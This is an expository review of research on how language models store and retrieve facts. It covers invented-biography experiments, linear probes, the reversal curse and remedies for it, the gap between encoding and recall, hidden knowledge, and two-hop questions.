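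The part of the model that supplies the attributes also varies between models. Choe, Cho and colleagues (2025) compared 17 models in *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* GPT and Llama models fitted the earlier account, but in models based on Qwen, early attention layers contributed more than early MLPs. One of their tests did not show this difference, which they attribute to the test not fully suppressing attention. A stronger intervention supported their conclusion.

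When a model looks up a fact can matter as much as which component does the lookup. *Too Late to Recall* (2025) found two active sites in every language model it tested, one at the entity's tokens in early layers and one at the last token in middle to late layers. In LLaVA models, which extend language models to handle images, only the later site was active, so these models apparently can't use the early lookup that the underlying language model relies on. Two-hop questions raise a similar problem because a model has to find the first answer early enough to look up the second.

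A single fact doesn't seem to be stored in a single place either. Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg (2026), in *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process*, froze the subject's activations at one layer and fed them unchanged into all the later layers. If the model still answered correctly, the subject needed no further processing after that layer. On average, this point came at about layer 5 of 32 in Llama 3.1 8B and layer 8 of 36 in Qwen3 8B. They then looked for a set of layers in which removing any layer would lose the answer. These sets usually contained several layers, and they skipped at least one layer in 33% of cases for Llama and 79% for Qwen. For about 80% of facts, they also found a second, deeper set that gave the same answer. They could show this only by interfering with the model, so they don't know whether it uses these backup sets when it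 runs normally.

*Tracing How Language Models Integrate Temporal Anchors into Factual Recall* (2026) studied prompts that specify a time and found that changing the relation changes which attention heads read from the subject. MLPs in the upper layers then help select the answer that fits the year.

These studies mostly trace facts that a model recalls correctly, so they provide little evidence about why recall fails. Controlling the training data helps researchers investigate these failures.

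### A hundred thousand invented people

Allen-Zhu and Li (2023), in *Physics of Language Models*, invented 100,000 people. For each person, a program randomly picked a unique name, a birth date, a birth city, a university, a major and an employer, then added the city of the employer's headquarters. It then wrote a six-sentence biography with the facts in a fixed order, choosing each sentence from about 50 templates. One biography begins with Anya Briar Forger's birth on October 2, 1996, and ends with her job at Meta Platforms in Menlo Park.

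The researchers trained small models from scratch on these biographies, then fine-tuned them on questions about half of the people, such as "What is the birth city of Anya Briar Forger?" They tested the models on questions about the other half, whose biographies were in the training data but who appeared in none of the fine-tuning questions.

After training on one biography per person, a model with 124 million weights could reproduce the text almost perfectly, predicting the first token of each attribute correctly more than 99% of the time. Yet on average it answered only 9.7% of the questions about the second half of the people correctly. More than half of that average came from birth dates, which always followed the name in the biographies. The model got 33% of those right. A model with 682 million weights also failed after 1,350 passes through the biographies, as did models fine-tuned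 with many different settings.

Rewriting the biographies changed the result, although the facts stayed the same.

| Biographies of each person | Questions answered correctly |
|---|---|
| One, in the fixed order | 9.7% |
| One, with the sentences shuffled | 4.4% |
| Five with different wording, all in the fixed order | 41% |
| Five with the same sentences in different orders | 70% |
| Five with different wording, each shuffled | 96.6% |

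#### Why the name matters

To explain this, Allen-Zhu and Li trained probes to predict each attribute from the model's activations at different points in a biography. For models trained on one biography per person, a probe near the start predicted the employer correctly about 1% of the time. Accuracy stayed almost that low until the word just before the employer's name, where it jumped to nearly 100%. The model seemed to have learned something like "the person who was born on October 2, 1996, and studied communications at MIT works for Meta". This lets it complete the biography but doesn't help it answer a question that gives only a name.

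A fixed order makes this shortcut possible because the earlier sentences always identify the person. In shuffled biographies, any attribute may come first, so the model sometimes has to predict it from the name alone. After the model was trained on five varied, shuffled biographies per person, a probe could predict all six attributes almost perfectly before the text mentioned any of them.

A second probe received only the person's name. Across the different versions of the biographies, its accuracy closely followed the model's accuracy on questions. This result is the basis for the claim that a model encodes usable facts at the person's name, meaning that the activations it computes while processing the name already contain the employer or birthplace in a form that a nearly linear probe can extract. In the account by Geva and colleagues, attention also retrieves the attribute from this position.

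The researchers controlled the biographies, so these results show that varied text made the facts usable in small models. The evidence that encoding the facts at the person's name makes them usable is weaker, because accuracy on the probe and accuracy on the questions improved together. This is still the natural explanation, since a question about Anya's employer gives the model little besides her name to retrieve the answer from.

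This result makes encoding harder to distinguish from recall. Calderon and colleagues test for encoding by showing the model the original passage. By that test, a model trained on single biographies has encoded Anya's employer, so its failure to answer the question is a failure of recall. But fine-tuning on thousands of similar questions did not fix the failure, because it came from how the model had stored the fact. Similarly, a model taught about the velmick with one description in one order might link the snail shells to the sentence about sedge seeds instead of to the word "velmick".

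#### Other ways to make facts usable

Mixing questions about half of the people into the training text from the beginning also helped. Accuracy on the other half reached 86.6%, even with one unshuffled biography per person. The models first learned the answers to the questions, and only later learned to answer questions from the biographies. *Synthetic Mixed Training* (2026) suggests that generated questions and answers help other models in a similar way, by teaching them to use knowledge as well as store it.

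Varied text about some people can also help a model answer questions about others. Allen-Zhu and Li added another 100,000 people, whom they compare to celebrities, with five varied biographies each. Accuracy on the people with a single biography rose from 4.4% to 86.8%, although the text about them had not changed. The model had apparently learned to link attributes to names in general. Adding ordinary encyclopedia and book text instead did not help. Web training data includes varied text about many famous people, so a model trained on it may store even rarely mentioned facts in a usable form. Failures as complete as those in the first experiment are therefore less likely in practice.

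Zhang, Heinzerling and colleagues tested this in *Understanding Fact Recall in Language Models* (March 2026). They fine-tuned Llama-3.2-3B, a model already pretrained on ordinary text, on one biography each of 10,000 invented people. The model answered 35.9% of questions about the held-out people correctly when they trained it on the biographies first and the questions afterwards, and 74.7% when they mixed the two. The problem therefore also affects a larger model with ordinary pretraining, but less severely.

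The first version of the model correctly gave 79% of birth dates, which came first in the biographies, but only 16% of employers, which came fifth. Probes suggested that the model represented the same fact differently at the end of a long biography and in a short question. Most of this difference disappeared when Zhang and colleagues shortened the biography to the one relevant sentence. The distance from the person's name seems to have caused more trouble than the change from a statement to a question.

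### Classifying and comparing stored attributes

Answering "What did Anya study?" only requires a model to retrieve an attribute. In Part 3.2 of *Physics of Language Models* (2023), Allen-Zhu and Li tested questions that require one further step. They took models that had been trained on five varied, shuffled biographies of each person and could state birth dates and majors almost perfectly, then fine-tuned them on questions such as whether Anya was born in an even-numbered month. For other questions, they gave each of 100 majors an arbitrary score from 0 to 99, which the models had to learn from the examples.

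The table shows accuracy on new people after fine-tuning on questions about 50,000 others. In the last column, the model first writes the relevant attribute, such as "October", as a very short chain of thought.

| Question | Guessing | Answering at once | Writing the attribute first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Was she born in an even-numbered month? | 50% | 95% | 99.5% |
| Was she born in a later month than another person? | 54% | 86% | 99% |
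| What is the remainder when her major's score is divided by 5? | 20% | 32% | 99% |
| Does her major have a higher score than another person's? | 51% | 54% | 99.6% |
| What is the difference between the two scores? | 1% | 1% | 98% |

The last column rules out the simplest explanations. The models knew each person's major and could learn the scores and the arithmetic, but they failed when they had to use a major they had not written down. Their immediate answers barely improved when half of the training examples included written attributes, or when the models were first trained to state each attribute on request.

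The paper concludes that models struggle with even the simplest tasks of this kind, but their accuracy at judging whether a month is even rose from 60% with 2,500 people in the training data to 95% with 50,000. They learned this task very inefficiently, needing more than 4,000 examples per month for a rule that covers only 12 months. When comparing majors, a larger model did little better than guessing even after 2.5 million examples.

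Some models gave a full birth date correctly but often failed when asked only for the year. The biographies always put the month and day first, and the models apparently had to write those before they could give the year.

The order of the layers suggests an explanation, though these experiments did not test it. An attribute reaches the last token only in the upper layers, leaving few layers to calculate anything from it. If the model writes "October" first, the word enters again at the bottom layer and can pass through every layer.

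The researchers also asked GPT-4 to compare the birth dates of people from Wikipedia, which it could state correctly 99% of the time. When it had to compare them without writing them down, it was right 71.1% of the time for people born between 1900 and 1950, but only 52.3% for those born between 1900 and 1910. The researchers suggest that GPT-4 had seen fewer examples from the earlier period. But dates within a decade are also closer together, so roughly knowing when someone lived would help less. Similar failures occurred in May 2024. More recent models may do better, and many now write out their reasoning anyway.

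The experiments with invented people are the clearest evidence that a model can state a fact without being able to use it. The models answered the direct question almost perfectly but failed an indirect one that required only one more step. They also scored close to zero on reverse questions, which gave a person's attributes and asked for the name. However, the controlled results come from models with fewer than a billion weights, trained almost entirely on biographies.

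### Active and inert facts

In *Knowledge That Is Linear Before Fine-Tuning Generalizes After It*, Mehri and Schütze (2026) looked for a similar difference among the real facts that larger models know. They call a fact active if a model can build on it when learning something new, and inert if the model can recall it but can't build on it. The same fact may be inert in one task and active in another.

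#### From Paris to a crab

Models know that Paris is in Europe and Tokyo is in Asia. For their test, the researchers gave each continent a random animal, such as a crab for Europe and a zebra for Asia, and fine-tuned the model to link each place to its continent's animal. They wrote the training sentences as descriptions of emblems in a novel, for example "The emblem of Italy shows the crab", to avoid contradicting what the model knew. None of the sentences mentioned continents or explained the rule.

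The researchers then tested the models on places they had left out of the fine-tuning. A model that has learned "crab" for Paris and Italy can answer "crab" for Munich only if it uses something it learned about Munich before fine-tuning. The model had to choose among the animals used for that relation, and the test sentence was worded differently from those in training. Every model learned the places in the training set perfectly, so a wrong answer about Munich was not due to too little training.

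They repeated this for 70 relations, including companies and their headquarters, on 11 models with 2 to 27 billion weights. Before fine-tuning, they measured two things for each relation. One was recall, meaning how often the model chose the right continent when completing "Paris is located in".

The other was how well a linear probe could read the continent from the activations at the word "Paris". The researchers first compressed these activations into 16 numbers, z. The probe then calculated a probability for each continent:

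probabilities = softmax(Wz + b)

W and b are numbers learned from examples, and softmax turns the resulting scores into probabilities that add up to 1. The researchers tested the probe only on places that were not in its training examples, and gave each continent equal weight. They subtracted the accuracy of always naming the most common answer from the probe's accuracy. The result is the relation's linear readability, which they call Pre-linearity.

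#### What predicted success

In all 11 models, relations that were easier to read linearly before fine-tuning generalized better to new subjects afterwards. The table gives the range of correlations across models.

| Measured before fine-tuning | Correlation with accuracy on new subjects |
|---|---|
| Linear readability | 0.87 to 0.92 |
| Linear readability, controlling for recall | 0.79 to 0.86 |
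| Linear readability, controlling for all four other factors | 0.70 to 0.82 |
| Recall | 0.63 to 0.74 |
| Recall, controlling for linear readability | 0.40 to 0.58 |

The four factors are recall, the number of possible answers, the number of subjects in training, and how often the subjects appear in the Dolma text collection. Such controls are necessary because some relations are easier than others. For example, *Tracing Relational Knowledge Recall in Large Language Models* (2026) found that the range of answers a relation allows predicts how well probes perform.

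Measured by squared correlation, linear readability alone accounts for 76% to 85% of the variation between relations in how well they generalized. After all four controls, it still accounts for roughly half to two thirds of the remaining variation. Recall also helps predict success, but much less once linear readability is known.

The random choices in the experiment made little difference. In one model, new assignments of animals and new training runs gave correlations of 0.92 to 0.93. Replacing the animals with words from 13 other categories gave 0.91 to 0.93.

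The models' mistakes also suggest that fine-tuning builds on the same information that the probe reads. If a model answered "zebra" for Munich, the researchers translated this back into "Asia" and checked whether Asia was among the probe's top three guesses. The probe's top three guesses included 21.5% of the wrong answers, compared with 8.8% when the researchers shuffled those answers. The original model's top three answers included 11.5%, compared with 7.3% after shuffling. Most wrong answers were in neither list.

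#### What the correlation leaves open

Mehri and Schütze did not test whether making a relation easier or harder to read changes generalization, so their result is correlational, and something they did not measure could affect both. The result fits well with the experiments on invented biographies, where researchers controlled the training text and the facts a model could use were again those a probe could read from the name.

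The two measures are also similar, because both involve learning to sort the same places by continent. The probe learns to do this from the places' activations, and the fine-tuned model learns to do it with animals as labels. It is not very surprising that a grouping that is easy for one to learn is also easy for the other. But recall involves no new learning. The experiment is therefore good evidence about which facts help a model learn a new pattern, but weaker evidence about which facts it can use in an ordinary indirect question.

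The model also had to infer, without being told, that continents mattered, and it had to name the animal immediately. A model that first wrote "Munich is in Europe, like Paris" might give the right answer even for a relation that counts as inert here.

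## Reversed questions and rarely mentioned facts

Allen-Zhu and Li's models could give a person's attributes but could almost never identify the person from those attributes. Researchers call this failure the reversal curse. A model may not have stored the link from the attributes to the person, or it may have stored the link but failed to recall it. Rarely mentioned facts raise the same problem, because they may appear in the training text only a few times and always in the same order.

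### The original experiments

Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) named the effect in *The Reversal Curse* and tested it on invented celebrities. They used GPT-4 to generate names and descriptions, then paired them at random. Thirty celebrities always appeared with the name first, as in "Daphne Barrington is the director of 'A Journey Through Time'". Another thirty always appeared with the description first, and a further thirty appeared in both orders, in separate documents, to show the model that such facts can be stated either way. Each fact had 30 wordings per order. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-3 on these sentences, then tested it with new wordings in both orders.

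| Order in training | Tested in the same order | Tested in the reverse order |
|---|---|---|
| Name first | 50.0% | 0.0% |
| Description first | 96.7% | 0.1% |

The name-first score is lower partly because a description is harder to reproduce word for word than a name.

A model that answers a reversed question wrongly may still have learned something about the reversed fact, since the right name could have been its second choice. Berglund and colleagues compared the probability the model gave the right name with the probability it gave a random name from the training set. They found no detectable difference in any of 12 training runs, on models with 350 million to 175 billion weights. Training on a much larger set of facts didn't help either. Models could reverse a fact stated in the prompt, so the problem affected only facts learned in training.

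The researchers also asked GPT-4 for the parents of 1,000 real celebrities. It named a parent correctly 79% of the time, which gave 1,573 child-parent pairs. They then gave it each parent's name and asked for the famous child. It succeeded for 33% of the pairs, even though one right answer in ten attempts counted as a success. For example, GPT-4 correctly named Mary Lee Pfeiffer as Tom Cruise's mother, but could not name her son. The gap is wider than the difference between 79% and 33%, because the second test used only pairs that GPT-4 had already got right in the forward direction.

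This comparison is weaker evidence about the cause, because nobody outside OpenAI knew what data GPT-4 was trained on. Its training may also have led it to withhold information about private people. But the Llama-1 models had no such training, and they were also much better at naming the parent than the child.

Newer models correctly answer most reverse questions about well-documented facts, but the 2023 experiments still show what happens when a fact appears in the training data in only one order.

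### Why next-word training strengthens one direction

Consider a very simple model with one weight, W(x→y), for each pair of words. The weight measures how strongly x supports y as the next word. Suppose the model trains on a sentence about the invented bird from earlier, shortened to "velmick, shells". It gives the right next word the probability

p(shells | velmick) = exp W(velmick→shells) / Σ exp W(velmick→y)

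where the sum runs over every word y. Training reduces the loss, −log p(shells | velmick), by moving each weight against the slope of the loss.

| Weight | Slope of the loss | Effect of training |
|---|---|---|
| velmick→shells | p(shells \| velmick) − 1, which is negative | Rises |
| velmick→any other word y | p(y \| velmick), which is positive | Falls |
| shells→velmick | 0 | None |

Answering a reverse question requires the last weight, which never enters the calculation. *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (Jeon, Shin and colleagues, 2026) reviews a 2024 proof of a similar result for a simplified one-layer transformer. As training proceeds, the probability of the correct answer approaches 1 in the forward direction but never exceeds that of a random guess in reverse.

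Learning a fact in one direction doesn't help with the other, though in principle it could, since large language models have many layers and many facts share the same weights. Berglund and colleagues suggest as an explanation that training on "A is B" may change the model's representation of A to include information about B. Changing the representation of B as well would help with reverse questions, but each update improves only the current prediction. This fits the account of forward recall by Geva and colleagues, in which a model gathers attributes at the subject's last token. A reverse question supplies "snail shells" instead of the subject, and training has not led the model to gather "velmick" there.

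### Whether the model misunderstands the relation

A model might also fail because it doesn't know how relations invert, for example that if A is B's father, B is A's son. In *Memorization, Emergence, and Explaining Reversal Failures*, Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2026) separated this knowledge from the effect of word order. They trained small models from scratch on text about invented people. The text stated thousands of family relationships both ways, as "A is the father of B" and "B is the son of A", but gave the test cases only in the first form.

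| Question | Right answer | Did the text state this fact? | Same order as the text? | Best accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who is the son of A? | B | No | Yes | Above 95% |
| Who is the father of B? | A | Yes | No | About 50% |

The models did better on a fact they had to infer than on one that had been stated directly. They had evidently learned how "father" and "son" are related, so a failure to learn that relation can't explain the wrong answers. The gap between forward and reverse questions was similar for symmetric relations such as "friend", even though "A is B's friend" and "B is A's friend" mean the same thing.

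When the text gave people's jobs in both orders, the gap almost vanished. The models were small and trained on template sentences, mostly with a single run per setting. Zhu and colleagues did not test reverse questions on a model already trained on ordinary text.

### Attempts to restore reversal

The obvious remedy is to train the model on both orders. In *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse*, Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024) used every training text twice, once as written and once with the word order reversed, while keeping chosen strings such as names intact. Their models did far better on reversal tasks than standard models trained with the same amount of computation. The researchers argue that adding more ordinary text would not solve the problem, because word frequencies are so uneven that some facts remain rare even in trillions of words.

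Other remedies change what the model has to predict. *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse* (2023) reports that GLM, a model trained to fill in blanks, scored about 80% on a reversal task where Llama scored 0%. A modified fine-tuning method raised Llama's score by about 70 percentage points.

Masked diffusion models also learn by restoring missing words, and generate text by filling in blanks over several steps. Given "___ lines its nest with snail shells", such a model must predict "velmick" from "snail shells". It is less obvious why this should help when the shells come first, as in "Snail shells line the nest of the ___". Jeon and colleagues answer this for a one-layer model, in which the support that "shells" at position j gives to "velmick" in a blank at position i is

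α(i, j) × Y(shells→velmick)

The attention weight α depends on where the two words are, but the stored link Y does not. Filling in a blank at the start of the sentence strengthens Y, which the model can reuse when the blank is at the end. A proof under simplifying assumptions also shows that the attention scores in the two arrangements tend to rise and fall together. Tests on two large diffusion models, LLaDA and Dream, fit the theory. However, *Factual Access States in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) cites analyses in which diffusion models still fail some reverse questions, and warns that an edit made through one direction of a fact may not affect answers to questions asked in the other direction.

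#### The identity bridge

In *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge*, Ma, Huang and colleagues (2026) kept next-word training and added statements that link a person to themselves, such as "The name of Alice is Alice", but no reversed facts. These statements can change which solution training finds, even though they contain no information about who is married to whom.

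A toy version shows how. Suppose Alice's husband is Bob, and a model stores its links in a small table.

| | Supports "Alice" | Supports "Bob" |
|---|---|---|
| Given "Alice" | 1 (identity) | 1 (forward fact) |
| Given "Bob" | ? | 1 (identity) |

In the one-layer model that Ma and colleagues study, training favours the table with the smallest nuclear norm, a measure that is lower when the rows repeat the same pattern. Putting 1 instead of 0 in the empty cell makes both rows the same and lowers the norm from √5, or about 2.24, to 2. The favoured table therefore includes the link from Bob to Alice. If the model has only the forward fact to fit, training does not favour filling that cell. The full proof also involves the relations, and assumes that "husband" and "wife" have opposite representations.

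To test the idea, the researchers fine-tuned the 1-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.2 on 100 invented marriages. After training on forward facts alone, the model answered almost no reverse questions correctly. When the training data also included the identity statements, it answered about half correctly.

"The wife of Alice's husband is Alice" worked, provided that the forward facts appeared several times, but "The name of Alice is Alice" did not. The working sentence adds no new fact, but it trains the model to give "Alice" as the answer to a question about a wife. The model then only has to treat "Bob" and "Alice's husband" as interchangeable. Accuracy fell as the names got longer, from nearly 100% for numbers that fit in one token to only 10% for names of three tokens. The model also tended to learn the shortcut of copying the name after "wife of", which led it to answer that Bob's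 wife is Bob. These results are evidence that next-word training can produce reversal, but the method is not yet a practical cure.

### Facts that a model stores but cannot recall

Ordinary training text states many facts in several orders. To measure how often models trained on it still fail on reversed questions, Calderon and colleagues built WikiProfile, a set of 2,150 facts from Wikipedia with ten questions about each. One fact is that the bassist Bobby Paterson formed the band Love and Money with three former members of Friends Again. The forward question asks for the bassist, and the reverse question asks for the band.

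A language model wrote the questions, and a search engine helped remove any with more than one right answer. Thirteen models then answered each question eight times, both with and without a chain of thought. For a question q with c correct and i incorrect answers, the grade is

g(q) = c / (c + i)

A fact f is encoded if the model passes either of the two tasks that supply the original passage, E(f):

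g(q) > 0.5 for some q in E(f)

The model knows the fact if it passes all four questions without the passage, Q(f):

g(q) > 0.5 for every q in Q(f)

The researchers always tested encoding without a chain of thought, so that a model could not reason its way to an answer it had not stored.

The frontier models tested, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, had encoded 95% to 98% of the facts. They failed to recall 25% to 33% of the facts without a chain of thought (26% to 34% in the paper's results section) and 11% to 12% with one. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of facts that a model had not encoded fell from 85% at 1 billion parameters to 23% at 27 billion. As model size increased, failures to recall encoded facts made up a larger share of the remaining errors.

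Rare facts and facts asked about in reverse were the hardest to recall. The table shows the share of encoded facts that two models recalled. The last column is the sum of the first column and the published gains from reasoning.

| | Without chain of thought | With chain of thought |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro, most viewed fifth of pages | 84.6% | 95.9% |
| Gemini 3 Pro, least viewed fifth of pages | 63.3% | 83.4% |
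| GPT-5, forward questions | 82.9% | about 95% |
| GPT-5, reverse questions | 74% | about 93% |

Gemini 3 Pro encoded 99.5% of the facts from the most viewed pages and 94.5% of those from the least viewed, a gap of 5 percentage points. The gap in recall was 21 points. Calderon and colleagues conclude that frontier models usually store obscure facts but have trouble retrieving them.

#### How much the two rules matter

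The rule for knowing a fact is much stricter than the rule for encoding it, and this alone could produce a large gap between the share of facts encoded and the share known. Suppose a model has a 90% chance of passing any question about a fact, whether or not it sees the passage. If its results on different questions were independent, it would pass at least one of two questions for 99% of facts, but all four for only 66%. Calderon and colleagues report similar figures.

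The same argument applies to rare facts. In this simple model, the encoding rates of 99.5% for popular facts and 94.5% for rare ones correspond to pass rates of about 93% and 77% on a single question. A language model would then pass all four questions for 75% of popular facts and 34% of rare ones, a wider gap than the observed one. Results on questions about the same fact are surely not independent, so the rules probably explain only part of the difference. A cleaner test of retrieval would compare results on one forward question with and without the passage. WikiProfile includes the questions needed for this.

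Every fact in WikiProfile, including the rare ones, comes from a Wikipedia article, and developers are likely to give Wikipedia a prominent place in the training text. Models may have encoded far fewer of the facts that appear only on obscure web pages.

#### What a chain of thought recovers

In models trained to reason, a chain of thought recovered 40% to 65% of the facts that the models had encoded but did not otherwise know, and less than 20% of the facts they had not encoded. This supports the view that reasoning often helps a model find a stored fact, although unencoded facts are also likely to be harder to work out.

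Calderon and colleagues found that reasoning also increased the number of questions that these models answered correctly nearly every time. More varied answers can't explain this gain, because they would only give a model more lucky guesses, such as two right answers in eight instead of none. By contrast, the Gemma 3 models had no special training in reasoning. When prompted to write out their reasoning, they were more likely to produce at least one right answer but less likely to be right consistently.

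A model asked where Oasis first played might recall that the band came from Manchester and that the Boardwalk was a club there. Those details could help it retrieve the answer or merely support a good guess. Calderon and colleagues favour the first explanation because each fact needs only one step, but they can't completely rule out the second.

### Whether recognising an answer shows a shared fact

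On the multiple-choice versions of WikiProfile's questions, nine of the 13 models did better on reverse questions than on forward ones, and the other four did about equally well on both. Calderon and colleagues argue that the models must therefore have learned the association in both directions, and that the reversal curse is a failure of recall.

But recognising an answer doesn't require a link in both directions. You can't easily search Elga and Rayo's ordinary phone book by number, but if someone suggests four names, you can look up each one and see which has the number. A model that has only a link from Love and Money to Bobby Paterson could do the same when given four bands as options, because "Love and Money" brings up "Bobby Paterson", which matches the question.

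A chain of thought could also work this way, with the model listing some Scottish bands, recalling the members of each and stopping when it reaches Paterson. Links that run only one way are therefore also compatible with the narrowing of GPT-5's gap between forward and reverse questions from 9 percentage points to 2.

Recognition may also need less learning than recall. *The Future of Facts* fine-tuned eight models on 150 invented facts and tested them throughout training. The models learned to tell right answers from wrong ones before they could produce the right answers. When training continued on unrelated facts, their ability to produce the answers collapsed, while their ability to recognise them declined more slowly. GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3 Flash showed a similar pattern on share prices and basketball scores. When an event had too little coverage, they could neither recognise nor produce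 the figures. With somewhat more coverage they could only recognise them, and with enough they could do both. A rare fact that a model recognises but can't recall may therefore be partly learned, which a strict division between encoded and missing facts doesn't allow for.

In another test, the researchers replaced the answer to each invented fact and continued training. The models then produced the new answer but accepted both answers as correct. A model may therefore accept an answer that it wouldn't use elsewhere.

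*LMs as Task-Specific Knowledge Bases* (2026) goes further and argues that models store facts separately for different kinds of task. If so, success on multiple-choice questions would be an even poorer guide to success on open ones. In *Knowing but Not Saying* (2026), fine-tuning a model on a specialised field reduced its accuracy on TriviaQA, a set of open factual questions, from 65% to 44%, while its scores on two multiple-choice exams held steady or rose slightly. The exams ask about different facts from TriviaQA, so this is only weak evidence that the model could still recognise the answers it no longer gave.

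#### One entry or two

Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026), in *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, looked inside models that had learned to answer reversed questions. They compared two ways of training models to do this, both of which use blanks. In the first, models fill in blanks using the text on both sides. In the second, models still learn to predict the next word, but each sentence appears first with a blank and then in full. For example, a model reads "___ is the director of 'A Journey Through Time'" and then has to predict "Daphne Barrington" at the start of the full sentence.

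Most facts appeared in both orders, but some appeared only in the forward order, and the researchers tested reverse questions about those. Models trained with ordinary next-word prediction scored close to zero. Both remedies partly worked, but only if the blanks sometimes covered the first name in the fact.

| Data | Blank-filling model | Next-word model with blanks | Either model, if blanks never cover the first name |
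|---|---|---|---|
| Abstract symbols | 100% | 99.5% | 0% |
| Nonsense words | 60.2% | 16.7% | 0% |
| Invented celebrities | 86.4% | 45.0% | 0% |

The models therefore learned the reverse direction only when training made them predict the first name from the rest of the sentence, not by working it out from the forward direction.

The researchers then compared the activations from which a model predicts the missing name in forward and reverse questions, and found that those for the two directions of a fact were far apart. They also trained a linear probe to judge, from the difference between two activations, whether they came from a fact and its reverse or from two different facts. The probe could not distinguish a fact's reverse from an unrelated fact in the next-word model, and in the blank-filling model it mostly confused the reverse with other facts about the same subject. Coda-Forno and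 colleagues conclude that under both remedies the model probably stores the two directions as separate entries, although they acknowledge that a linear probe could miss a more complicated connection.

The comparison of activations is weaker evidence than the zeros in the last column. Just before a model answers, its activations reflect the name it is about to output, and that name differs between the forward and reverse questions. The activations could therefore differ greatly even if both answers came from one stored fact.

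The work of Jeon and colleagues on diffusion models is compatible with separate entries, although it may seem to support shared storage. In their analysis, a model can use the link from "shells" to "velmick" whichever word comes first. The link from "velmick" to "shells" is still a different weight, so the model can handle both word orders without storing the fact as one shared entry.

### Answers that a model almost never produces

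A fact can be hard for a model to recall even when the question is asked in the usual direction. *Inside-Out* (Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models have hidden knowledge, meaning that they hold more facts than their answers reveal. The researchers asked three models with 7 to 9 billion weights about 1,700 questions on spouses, manufacturers, record labels and authors. They randomly sampled 1,000 answers to each question from each model, and another model graded them. If the expected answer never appeared, the researchers added it to the sampled answers.

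They define knowledge of a question by how well a scoring method separates right answers from wrong ones:

K = (pairs in which the right answer scores higher) / (all pairs of a right and a wrong answer)

A score of 1 means that every right answer ranks above every wrong one. Some scoring methods used only the model's output, such as the probability of producing the answer or of calling it true when asked. Another applied a linear probe to the model's activations after the model had processed the question and a possible answer.

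Gemma 2 9B, for example, had to name the maker of the Volvo B58, a bus. BMW makes an engine also called the B58. The candidate answers included two right ones ("Volvo" and "Volvo Buses") and four wrong ones, which makes eight pairs of a right and a wrong answer. The model was most likely to say "BMW", and ranking the answers by their probability put three of the eight pairs in the right order. Asking the model whether each answer was true put five in the right order. The probe ordered all eight correctly, although the model never answered "Volvo Buses" in 1,000 attempts.

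On average, K was 40% higher with the probe than with the best method based on outputs. The difference was 57% for Gemma and 14% for Llama 3 8B. In 9% of questions, the probe ranked the expected answer above every wrong one even though the model had never produced it. The share fell to 7.2% when the model also had to have produced no correct answer in any wording and given the expected answer a probability below 1%.

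Some of these successes could be luck, especially when the model's attempts included only a few different wrong answers. But the probe was trained on right answers that the models gave readily, and if it had only learned to favour likely answers, it would have ranked these very unlikely ones last.

The probe is given the right answer to evaluate, so this is also a test of recognition. Some of the results could be explained by links that work in only one direction. If the training text mostly names an author before their book, a model may have a link from the author to the book but not from the book to the author. When asked who wrote the book, the model might never produce the author's name, yet its activations could register a match once the name is in the input. In that case, hidden knowledge and the reversal curse would partly be the same problem.

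Repeated attempts can help only if at least one of them produces the right answer. The models answered correctly 21.2% of the time when they always chose the most likely next word, and 23.7% when the probe picked the best of the 1,000 attempts. Accuracy reached 32.0% when the researchers added the right answer to lists that lacked it, so the probe could often have chosen the right answer if the model had produced it.

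Reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good answers, can help it recall some of these facts. *Beyond Reasoning* (2026) reports that rewarding a model's rare correct answers made it give them reliably, without teaching it new facts. But the method can only reward correct answers that the model sometimes produces, so it is unlikely to help with answers that don't appear even once in 1,000 attempts.

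## Questions that require combining two or more facts

A two-hop question tests whether a model can use one stored fact to look up another. In the earlier example, let A be the velmick, B Estonia and C Tallinn, and let r₁ and r₂ be the relations "breeds in" and "has as its capital". The question asks for

C = r₂(B), where B = r₁(A)

The model has to find B, the bridge entity, and then start a second lookup from it, which neither single question requires.

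With a chain of thought, the model can answer the two single-fact questions in turn. If it answers them correctly 90% and 80% of the time, and its errors are independent, it should get about 72% of two-hop questions right. A much lower score without a chain of thought suggests that the model has both facts but can't connect them.

The order of the layers may be part of the reason. If only the lower layers link Estonia to its capital, and the model doesn't identify "Estonia" until the middle layers, it has already passed the layers that could supply the capital.

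### Two invented facts

For one experiment, Balesni and colleagues invented 693 triplets of a person, a spouse and the spouse's birthplace. In one triplet, Russ is married to Hay, who was born in a city called Showing. For 450 triplets, the training data included the two single facts and the two-hop question, answered with and without a chain of thought, so that the models could learn to combine facts. For the other 243, the data included only the single facts, and the researchers kept the two-hop questions for the test. Each fact and question in the training data had 30 wordings, which made 68,580 question-answer pairs in total.

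Without a chain of thought, all four models (Llama 3 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4o) scored at chance. They could combine the facts with one, so missing facts can't explain the failure. In the two open models, where the researchers could also check probabilities, the right answers were no more probable than answers shuffled at random among the questions, so these models were not narrowly missing the right city.

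#### Two attempts to force a connection

Balesni and colleagues first tried to store the facts in the order the model would need them. They trained only layers 0 to 12 of Llama 3 8B on the marriages, then only layers 12 to 24 on the birthplaces, and finally all the layers on two-hop questions. The model still failed, but this is not a perfect test of layer order, because training in stages also made the model worse at recalling the single facts. Even without this experiment, a bad order could not have been the whole problem. If facts ended up in random layers, about half the pairs would be in the right order by chance, and the model should have answered about half the questions.

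The researchers then added a training objective that rewarded the model for representing the spouse in its tenth layer while it read a phrase such as "Russ's spouse". The model learned to do this for the training questions but not for the test questions, so the experiment can't show what would happen if a model did find the spouse internally. The objective also gave no reward for using the spouse to find a birthplace.

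#### Facts that appear together

Llama 3 8B did better than chance when both facts about a triplet were always in the same training document. The model may not have looked up two separate facts to do this. Balesni and colleagues point out that next-word training can link "Russ" directly to "Showing" when "Showing" appears shortly after "Russ".

The model also did better than chance without fine-tuning when the prompt supplied the facts, mixed with those of ten other triplets. It could then read both facts from the prompt instead of retrieving them from its weights.

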